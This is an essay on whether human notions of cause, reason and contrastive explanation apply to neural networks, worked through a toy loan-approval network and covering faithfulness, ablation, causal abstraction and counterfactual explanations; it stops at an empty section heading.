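# Whether human notions of explanation apply to machine learning models

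## The question, and what a neural network gives us to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science concerned with explaining to people why a machine learning model gave a particular output. Most of its methods are based on the everyday idea of explanation, in which people explain events and each other's behavior by naming causes, reasons and goals. Researchers disagree about whether those notions apply to neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI.

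When a bank officer refuses a man a loan, he can ask her why. She might answer that his debts are larger than his income and that he has twice paid late. She leaves out most of his file and mentions only the two facts that influenced her decision and that he can do something about. A neural network can refuse the same man based on the same file, and software can print the officer's explanation below the refusal, but it is much less clear what in the network would make that explanation true.

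### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers describing a case and produces a number standing for a verdict, using layers of simple units called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces any negative value with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds the next layer. *The New Associationism* (2026) uses "deep learning" to mean networks with many such layers trained by a procedure called backpropagation. Networks typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions, according to Buijsman and Durán's *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (2024).

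Here is one small enough to read in full. It has three inputs: income and debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and a count of late payments. Two hidden units stand between the inputs and the verdict:

h1 = max(0, debt − income)

h2 = max(0, late payments − 1)

The network refuses the loan when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5. Our applicant has an income of 2, a debt of 3 and 2 late payments. So h1 = 1, h2 = 1, the score is 2, and the network refuses him. The network consists of eleven numbers, including the constants, the threshold and the weights that are zero, such as the weight h1 gives to late payments.

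I wrote these by hand, but real weights come from training.

Engineers collect past cases with known outcomes and choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the known outcomes. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the step size. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives ∂L/∂w in one backward pass through the layers.

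The loan network can illustrate one step of this. Suppose that partway through training it already has its two hidden units but gives each a weight of only 0.2 in the final sum. The applicant's score is then 0.4, and the network approves him. The training data list him as a defaulter, with a target score of 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and its slope for each of the two final weights is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 1 = −1.2. A step size of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.32. His score becomes 0.64, and the network now refuses him. Other cases change the weights further until they settle, here at 1 each. The procedure raised the two weights because that reduced the error, without any assessment of whether debt is a good reason to refuse somebody.

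### Why every number is not enough

Anyone can read the finished loan network. Since late payments come in whole numbers, its behaviour can be stated as a rule: refuse anybody with two or more late payments, or with debts more than 5,000 euros above income. A bank running a network with a billion weights has the same access to its network, and can print every weight, record every activation and rerun any case. It still won't have such a rule after doing all this.

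Neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but Buijsman and Durán apply his definition to machine learning, where the weights are too numerous for anyone to follow their adjustment directly and the final model is also hard to inspect.

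But a reader with unlimited patience would still be stuck. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces "a mountain of computer tape". The reader would still have to find turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had those concepts and knew what to look for. Nobody starts with such a vocabulary for a network's internal states, and some of what the network uses may not correspond to any human concept. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) locates the central difficulty in learned features that occupy high-dimensional spaces and are not straightforward to interpret, rather than in complexity itself, which brains and large collections of molecules share.

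The same problem has come up in European law. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let him understand and challenge the decision. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure is a sufficient explanation. A printout of a billion weights would therefore not be enough, since it is a complex formula.

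### What there is to explain

People who ask "Why did the network refuse?" may want quite different things. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing offered to explain it the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts explanations of machine learning by which part of the process fills each role.

The explanandum may be a single output. For our applicant, a complete explanation follows the arithmetic above from his debt and late payments to a score of 2. It may instead be the whole trained function, the pattern of verdicts over every possible applicant, which the two-part rule captures. Or it may be why training produced that function and not another. Explaining that requires the data, the loss and the optimisation procedure, because the applicant's file and the finished weights are not enough.

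*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites two kinds of theoretical results on training: mathematical bounds that, though loose, help explain why networks often generalise better with more data, and convergence results for gradient methods in simple settings. These are real explanations, but they concern networks in general and don't explain why a model approved or rejected a particular loan application.

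It is easy to switch from explaining one thing to explaining another without noticing. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods. Asked why it called one a spider, it points to the eight legs. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training images. Both answers are sensible, but the first explains how the program used its rule on one picture, and the second explains how it came to have the rule. In the bank example, "people who pay late tend to default" might explain why training gave late payments a positive weight. It doesn't describe any step in the refusal itself, because the loan network stores only the weight, not the defaults. A loan officer, by contrast, could have had those defaults in mind as she decided.

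Räz points out that people subject to a decision may want only the model's output explained, but the best explanation of that output draws on the model's structure or its training. So what a bank's customers ask about does not by itself determine what the bank must disclose.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even once we have settled what to explain, an explanation can go wrong in two ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. If we tell the applicant that the loan network refused him because his job looked insecure, he may well believe it, but the explanation is unfaithful because the network has no input for job security.

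Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. She cannot catch the error by reading more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test their faithfulness either, because an explanation can be useful without being at all faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what a model supposedly based its answer on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights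 misrepresent the model every time.

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being faithful but unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a network's activations into text and another rebuilds the activations from that text. The text could carry all the information needed for the rebuilding and still be a code that no human can read. A description in more ordinary words, such as one that says the model is deciding to soften bad news, is highly plausible but may be unfaithful.

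Testing for faithfulness is harder than defining it. One assumption behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without necessarily endorsing it. The assumption seems false, because a table listing a verdict for every possible applicant could match the loan network on all of them without ever subtracting income from debt. An explanation that mentions the subtraction would then be faithful to the network but not to the table. Other tests delete the supposedly important parts of an input and check whether the output changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that language models may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted, because they rely on what they learned in training, and that deletions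 can themselves cause odd behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass a strict test of faithfulness, because explanations lose information when they simplify. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or regions of input. That seems right, though someone still has to decide how much faithfulness is enough for a judge or a bank.

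### Whether to start from human explanation

Miller makes the best-known case for building AI explanations on the human kind. His survey drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and he highlights four findings about everyday explanation:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid.
- They expect one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and their biases influence which ones they select.
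- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical generalisation satisfies them only when a causal explanation comes with it.
- They explain things to somebody, and shape the explanation to what they think that person already believes.

He argues that most work on explainable AI had relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and that the people who understand models best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Citing the psychologists de Graaf and Malle, he adds that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This approach is still in use. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) appeals to people's habit of building causal models and their liking for concise explanations, and aims to generate such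 explanations for networks built from the same kind of unit as the loan network.

All of this evidence is about the people who receive explanations. It doesn't show whether a network contains anything that such explanations could describe. Miller takes explainable AI to reveal the underlying causes of a decision, so he assumes that there are causes to select from. Philosophers dispute what would count as a cause inside a network.

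In 2016 Jenna Burrell claimed that optimisation in high dimensions does not match human styles of reasoning. The mismatch is hard to see in the loan network, which has only three inputs and whose hidden units each compute something a banker would recognise. In a network with thousands of inputs, training can reduce the loss through combinations that nobody has a name for. The gradient step worked through above contains no term that rewards weights a person could describe in a sentence. We therefore have no reason to expect nameable combinations by default, although this does not prove that large networks always end up with unnameable ones.

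Humphreys goes further, arguing that computational science pushes humans away from the centre of how knowledge is gained, and that superior non-human authorities now exist in a growing number of fields. He calls the resulting problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities the "anthropocentric predicament". He argues that computational science therefore needs an epistemology that does not use the human knower as its standard. He was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* records their view as one side of a decades-long debate.

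One can accept both Humphreys's claim that a good computation need not be one a person could follow and Miller's claim that an explanation for a person has to suit that person. Humphreys distinguishes fully automated science from a hybrid situation, in which people still work with what the machines produce. He confines his argument to the hybrid situation and grants that nobody in it can wholly set human cognitive abilities aside. A refused applicant is plainly in that situation. A conflict arises when a method shaped to suit people is also supposed to describe what the network computed, and explanation methods are usually meant to do both.

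We can ask three questions about any notion that people use in explaining. The first is whether a network can meet the notion's conditions at all. For example, if giving a reason requires something that weighed considerations, does anything in the network's arithmetic qualify? The second is whether the methods built on the notion describe what the network computes or only produce sentences of a familiar form. The third is which purposes a mismatch matters for. A statement that never mentions the hidden units may be enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before he reapplies, as long as the change it recommends would get him the loan. An engineer trying to find out why the network refuses the wrong people will probably need more.

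## Causes inside a network

The loan network rejected our applicant because h1 and h2 added up to more than 0.5. Philosophers disagree about whether steps like these are causes and whether listing them explains anything.

### Three views of what a network offers

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to the rest of science. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In clinical use it agreed with experts 90% of the time across four categories. They apply four standard accounts of explanation to it:

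- The deductive-nomological account asks for a deduction of the event from true statements, at least one of them a law. The network's weights stand in for the laws and the pixel values for the particular facts, and the grade follows.
- The inductive-statistical account asks for a statistical law that makes the event probable. Details of the training procedure and data explain why the network's grades are usually accurate.
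- The causal-mechanical account traces the processes and interactions that led to the event, here signals passing from layer to layer.
- The new mechanist account describes the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, here the nodes and layers and what each does.

None of the four accounts of explanation limits how complex an explanation can be. A deduction can have a million premises, and a mechanism can have a million parts. According to Erasmus and colleagues, complexity instead makes explanations harder to understand. They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

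In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever in the machine produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. He thinks it is false if an explanation is a true description that somebody can give, because the outputs of deep networks then have none.

Páez gives several reasons, some better than others. One is that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the weights or know whether a description of them is true. This is false for any model whose weights are open. The bank can print all eleven numbers of the loan network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that only the amount of computation their tools require limits researchers' access to artificial networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025),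 in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly repeatable. Páez's description fits an outsider who can only send inputs to a company's closed model, but in that case the company's policy prevents access.

Páez also appeals to the textbook result that many settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. For example, swapping the loan network's two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves every verdict the same. This limits what anyone could infer about the weights from the data, but the bank can still read the weights in the file it runs.

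Páez's other objections are stronger. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, required laws to be general, but a list of one network's weights describes only that network. The statistical account falls short for single outputs too, because we can know that a reliable cat detector probably gets cats right without knowing how it recognised this one. Páez also objects, fairly, that nobody can make sense of a deep network's weights in terms of its inputs, although Erasmus and colleagues would call that a failure of understanding.

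Páez regards talk of causes in a network as an analogy, because each layer passes numbers to the next. Buijsman develops a similar idea in more detail in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. Causal processes occur in a computer chip, but the same model can run on many chips, and he takes the model to be an abstract mathematical object. Its output still depends on its input. If our applicant's debt had been 2, h1 would have been 0. Buijsman calls this dependence counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened in a different case, but denies that it is causal.

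One difficulty for Buijsman is that equations can be read in both directions. From h1 = 1 and an income of 2, we can work out that the debt is 3, yet we explain h1 by the debt and never the reverse. He gets the direction of explanation from the order in which any computer has to carry out the steps.

The three views lead to different practices. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, a hospital cannot use complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation, but it could hand over a printout and claim to have explained. It is therefore better to demand an explanation people can understand, which is close to what the Court of Justice required. Páez would judge a method by whether it helps users predict, repair or improve the system, and would accept a simplified model that is only "true enough". That standard can let through misleading explanations, since Jacovi and Goldberg's misleading highlights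 also helped their users. Buijsman's view changes laboratory practice least, but it separates questions about the model from questions about a faulty chip and allows theorems to serve as explanations. For example, a theorem shows that, outside special cases, no classifier can meet three common definitions of fairness at once, which explains why engineers who fix one kind of unfairness keep finding another.

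### Intervening on a network

Researchers can experiment on a network without settling this dispute. Most of them use the philosopher James Woodward's notion of cause, in which X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

Woodward requires that an intervention set a variable, cut it off from whatever normally determines it, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. A bank may find that it refuses a larger share of heavily indebted applicants than of others, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debt, since people with large debts may also pay late more often. Economists rarely meet all of Woodward's conditions, but an engineer can easily meet them by overwriting h1 with a number of her choosing, because the software then ignores debt and income at that point and leaves h2 alone. Buijsman finds that changes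 to a network satisfy the conditions once the word "cause" is replaced by "counterfactual dependence".

The simplest such experiment is an ablation. A researcher studying one component runs the network on an input and records the output. She then runs it again on the same input, but sets that component's activation to zero. The later layers compute from the altered value, and she compares the two outputs.

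Activation patching uses a value from another run instead of zero. A second applicant, a woman, has an income of 4, a debt of 3 and no late payments. Her h1 and h2 are both 0, and the network approves her. The researcher stores the man's h1, which is 1, and reruns the woman's case with that value in place of her own. The score becomes 1 and the network refuses her, so the man's h1 alone is enough to turn her approval into a refusal.

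### When no single part makes the difference

Ablating the loan network on the man's own case gives a more awkward result.

| Change to the man's run | h1 | h2 | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| Ablate h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| Ablate h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve |

Lawyers and ordinary people often decide whether something caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. The network would still have refused him without h1, and it would still have refused him without h2. Neither unit therefore counts as a cause under this test, although the two together plainly produced the refusal.

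Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough on their own. It is an old problem in human affairs, where a loan officer would say that either fact would have been enough. It is harder to handle in networks because they have so many parts. Testing every combination of two units takes four runs, but testing every combination of a hundred takes 2¹⁰⁰, more than 10³⁰, so researchers usually assess components one at a time. A search that kept only the units whose individual ablation changed the verdict would leave out both h1 and h2.

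*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats overdetermination as the main reason causal methods can yield several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. One of its examples is the "hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. In this effect, ablating part of a network can leave the behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary redundancy because the compensation comes after the intervention.

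A small addition to the loan network shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a later unit also receives the inputs and adds h3 = max(0, debt − income − h1) to the score. In every ordinary run h3 is zero. The network refuses an applicant with an income of 2, a debt of 3 and no late payments because h1 is 1. If we ablate h1, h3 rises to 1 and the network still refuses him. The but-for test therefore implies that h1 did not cause the refusal, although h1 alone produced it. A researcher could identify h1 as the cause by ablating it while holding h3 at the zero she recorded earlier, since the network would then approve him. But she would have to know about h3, which appeared inactive in every run before she intervened.

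Researchers now use causal methods to match networks to algorithms, and criticism of these methods has become common. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites recent critiques, including Aaron Mueller's 2024 paper *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects: Counterfactuals Pose Challenges for Interpreting Neural Networks*.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

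Those methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by finding the algorithms and internal features it uses. Knowing which units matter isn't enough to identify the algorithm a network follows, so researchers usually test claims about the algorithm with causal abstraction.

Let L be the network and H the proposed algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. In the formulation of Geiger and colleagues, H is an abstraction of L if

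τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

The intervention that researchers mostly use here is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching under another name. If h(x′) is the value that component h takes on input x′, the researcher computes

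f(x, h ← h(x′))

which is the network's output on x with h set to the value it would have had on x′. She makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they do.

We can test the two-part rule from the loan network this way. The algorithm has two yes-or-no variables, D for "debt is more than 5,000 euros above income" and P for "two or more late payments", and it refuses if either is true. We treat D as true when h1 is above 0.5, and P as true when h2 is 1 or more. If we give the man the woman's value of D, D is false and P is true, so the algorithm refuses him. In the network, h1 becomes 0 and h2 stays at 1, and the resulting score of 1 also means refusal. If we swap both values, the algorithm and the network both approve him. They also agree on every other swap between applicants, so the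 accuracy is 100%.

Whether the network matches the algorithm depends on which interventions we allow. If we set h1 and h2 to 0.3 by hand, the score is 0.6, so the network refuses, but D and P are both false, so the algorithm approves. No real applicant produces an h2 of 0.3, so swapping values between applicants never reveals this difference.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two kinds of faithfulness that such tests can fail to distinguish. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A table that only lists the loan network's verdicts is behaviourally faithful to the network but not explanatorily faithful. Explanatory faithfulness is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's notion. Interchange accuracy goes beyond comparing ordinary outputs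 because it scores outputs after a swap, but even a perfect score may not show what happened between the swap and the output.

### Whether there is one right explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many different explanations can fit the same network. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and accept either.

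They used both of the search methods that researchers apply to larger models. They first started from the network and looked for circuits (subsets of the units and connections) that reproduced every output with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings of each circuit's units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with 159 ways of locating them in it with perfect interchange accuracy.

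Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single one out.

Similarly, in the loan network, h1 alone, h2 alone and the two together are each sufficient circuits for the man's refusal. But only the whole network gives the right verdict for every applicant, since h1 alone would approve people whose only fault is paying late. Explaining more of a network's behaviour therefore rules out some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that training networks on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

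They acknowledge that their networks were toy models, although they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Later work on language models has produced mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for the same task in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, but concluded that they were functionally interchangeable. If so, the choice between them may matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined three families of language models and found that alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

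Another reply is that some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations have to differ if they describe a network at different levels of detail. We can describe the loan network by its weights or by its two-part rule without contradiction. This doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who fixed the behaviour and the method of simplification and still found incompatible explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. They may be right, but the tests could still fail to identify that explanation.

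Sutter and colleagues found a deeper problem with the map τ. They proved that if τ isn't restricted to linear maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it. Researchers commonly restrict τ to linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activations but not bend them, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

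Roughly speaking, if a layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough map can recover the input from it and compute the algorithm's variables itself. When the researcher changes a variable, the map can supply whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. The fit then comes from the map and isn't evidence of how the network works.

They showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their test task gives a model a sentence that mentions Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi hand something over, and the model has to supply "Juana" as the recipient. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched their algorithm to untrained, randomly initialised models of every size with 100% interchange accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model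 was fully trained.

Using only linear maps would not fully solve the problem. There is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In its experiments, more expressive maps made it easier to find spurious pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without that agreement showing where each variable is in the network.

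A better response is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised rather than found something in the network. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to allow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network to see whether it "finds" the algorithm there too. Neither check proves that an explanation is right, but the maps that scored perfectly on untrained models would fail at least the second.

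So a network can meet Woodward's conditions for having causes, and interventions can show that a component makes a difference. But showing that a network follows one particular algorithm takes much more evidence than a good score. People prefer a single coherent account and a definite conclusion, as Méloux and colleagues note, so someone who reads one neat explanation is unlikely to consider the other 45,542 explanations.

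### Causes in the network and causes in the world

People also prefer causes to statistics, according to Miller's survey. Woodward's account suggests a reason, though it is a guess about psychology. People can use a cause to work out what they could change, while a statistic only helps them predict what to expect. A loan applicant who learns that 30% of applicants like him default can't do much with the number. If he learns that his late payments led to the refusal, he can start paying on time.

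The cause of a refusal may be only correlated with default. Suppose that in a bank's records, people who applied at night defaulted more often because many of them worked night shifts at a factory that later closed. Training gives night applications a positive weight. When a researcher changes the time on a refused application from night to morning, the network approves it. By Woodward's test, the time of day caused the refusal, but it did not cause anybody to default. An applicant who reapplies in the morning gets the loan and is as likely to repay it as before.

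Páez separates what caused a model's prediction from what causes the thing it predicts. "We refused you because you applied at night" explains only the prediction, but a listener who wants causes will probably take it to explain default as well, and may decide that people who apply at night are reckless. Citing the statistic behind the refusal would correct him. The network counts night applications against people because such applicants defaulted more often in the training data.

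Statistics about the training data can be causes of a network's behavior. Buijsman describes facial recognition systems that worked well on light-skinned faces and much worse on dark-skinned ones. The training images were mostly of light-skinned people, and more representative data reduced the gap considerably. The engineers who had to fix those systems needed to know that the make-up of the data was the cause, and no experiment on a single photograph would have shown them that.

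## Contrastive explanation, or why this output rather than another

An applicant refused by a bank usually wants to know why it refused him but approved his neighbour, or why it refused him this year but not last year. He seldom wants to hear every cause of the refusal. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton studies such questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call the alternative the foil. In one of his examples, a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. The Indian government's failure to store food might explain that.

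Lipton requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He prefers this to David Lewis's account, which requires a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil if the foil had happened. Lewis's example was that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford.

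The loan network can meet Lipton's condition. It refused our applicant, who has an income of 2, a debt of 3 and two late payments, and approved the woman with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and no late payments. His lower income and his late payments explain why the network refused him rather than her. His debt also helped cause the refusal, but it isn't part of this explanation because she owes just as much. If we compare him instead with an approved man who has an income of 2, a debt of 2 and one late payment, the explanation is our applicant's higher debt and his extra late payment. In each comparison there are two differences, and either is enough for a refusal on its own. Lipton lists cases with several differences among the open questions for his account.

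He regards comparing two people as a substitute for a better experiment, comparing the man with himself in a world where he got the loan. Nobody can observe that world, so we look for somebody similar. With a network, we can run half of the better experiment by changing a number in the man's file and running the network again. But we can't work backward from an approval to what would have been different in the file, because many files lead to approval. Lipton thinks people name foils partly to deal with this problem. Adding "rather than her" narrows the question by holding fixed whatever the two applicants share, which here is the debt.

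### Who chooses the foil

The loan network has only two possible outputs, so the foil for one is the other. Real lenders also set interest rates, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, so the foil for a rejection could be a loan at a low rate or a high one. An applicant may need different things to qualify for each.

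A classifier with many classes gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. Suppose a program that labels pictures of animals adds 2 points to both "spider" and "beetle" for jointed legs, and 3 points to "spider" alone for having eight of them. By Lipton's condition, the eight legs help explain why the program answered "spider" rather than "beetle", but the jointed legs don't, because they add the same amount to both scores. The jointed legs do help explain why it answered "spider" rather than "snake". But the program scores every class and doesn't mark any of the others as the foil. An engineer could pick the class with the second-highest score, which may not be the alternative a user has in mind.

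Some methods avoid choosing a specific foil. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition of a contrastive explanation as a set of features, none of them dispensable, whose change can move the output to a different class, no matter which one. It then applies this definition to concepts instead of pixels. For some pictures of ships, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together from the network's internal representation changes the label. The foil here is "not a ship". Lipton found such foils the least helpful because there are so many ways for something not to happen.

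A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step scores every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities, giving token a the probability e^(z_a) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The sum cancels when we compare two tokens:

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b

We can ask a contrastive question about any pair of possible outputs. In the test sentence from the last section, Kristi hands something over and the model should continue with "Juana". If we ask why it outputs "Juana" rather than "Kristi", we are asking how it tracks the recipient. Why it outputs "Juana" rather than "her" is a question about phrasing, and the answer may involve other parts of the network.

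Software often draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, though. If "Juana" had a probability of 0.5 and "her" 0.4, the network explains why both were likely, but the random draw determined which one appeared. People also usually ask about whole answers. If somebody asks why a chatbot recommended surgery rather than waiting, no single token represents the foil, because the model could have recommended waiting in many different words.

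Contrastive explanation can still suit networks. As with a famine, the foil comes from the person asking, not the event itself. The difficulty comes when software has to supply the foil instead.

### The nearest change

Counterfactual explanations do this by searching for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people, for example, that the bank refused them because they earned £30,000 and would have approved them at £45,000. To find such a statement for an input x, they hold the weights w fixed and look for an altered input x′ that solves

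min over x′, max over λ: λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f_w(x′) is the network's output on the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises an input whose output differs from y′, and the second penalises one far from the original. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

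Our applicant gets his loan if h1 + h2 is at most 0.5. Late payments come in whole numbers, so they have to fall from 2 to 1, and the gap between debt and income has to fall from 1 to 0.5. He can close the gap in different ways:

| Change, besides one late payment fewer | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Debt down by 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Income up by 0.25 and debt down by 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.06 |

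If distance is the sum of the changes, every way of dividing the 0.5 gives the same total, so he has infinitely many nearest counterfactuals. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is smallest for an even split. With either measure, though, the search changes late payments and the gap together, so it handles the overdetermination that made one-at-a-time ablation fail.

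Wachter and colleagues suggest a weighted sum:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose it is 20,000 euros for income and 10,000 for debt at one bank. Raising income by 5,000 euros then counts as a change of 0.25 and cutting debt by 5,000 counts as 0.5, so the bank tells the man to earn more. A second bank uses the same network, but its customers' debts vary twice as much as their incomes, so it tells him to reduce his debt because that now counts as the smaller change.

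Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with an average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a result slightly above the mean. They asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Unweighted Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4, while the weighted sum gave an exam score of 34 and left the grade average unchanged. The student and the network were the same both times, so here too the distance measure, which people had chosen, determined which cause appeared in the explanation. For another student, the unweighted distance produced a grade average of −1.6.

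People also have to choose among too many true counterfactuals. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* discusses milk that went off because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody accepts her failure to do so as the explanation. The spread of incomes in a bank's records can't replace whatever leads us to pick Clover.

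### When the nearest change is invisible

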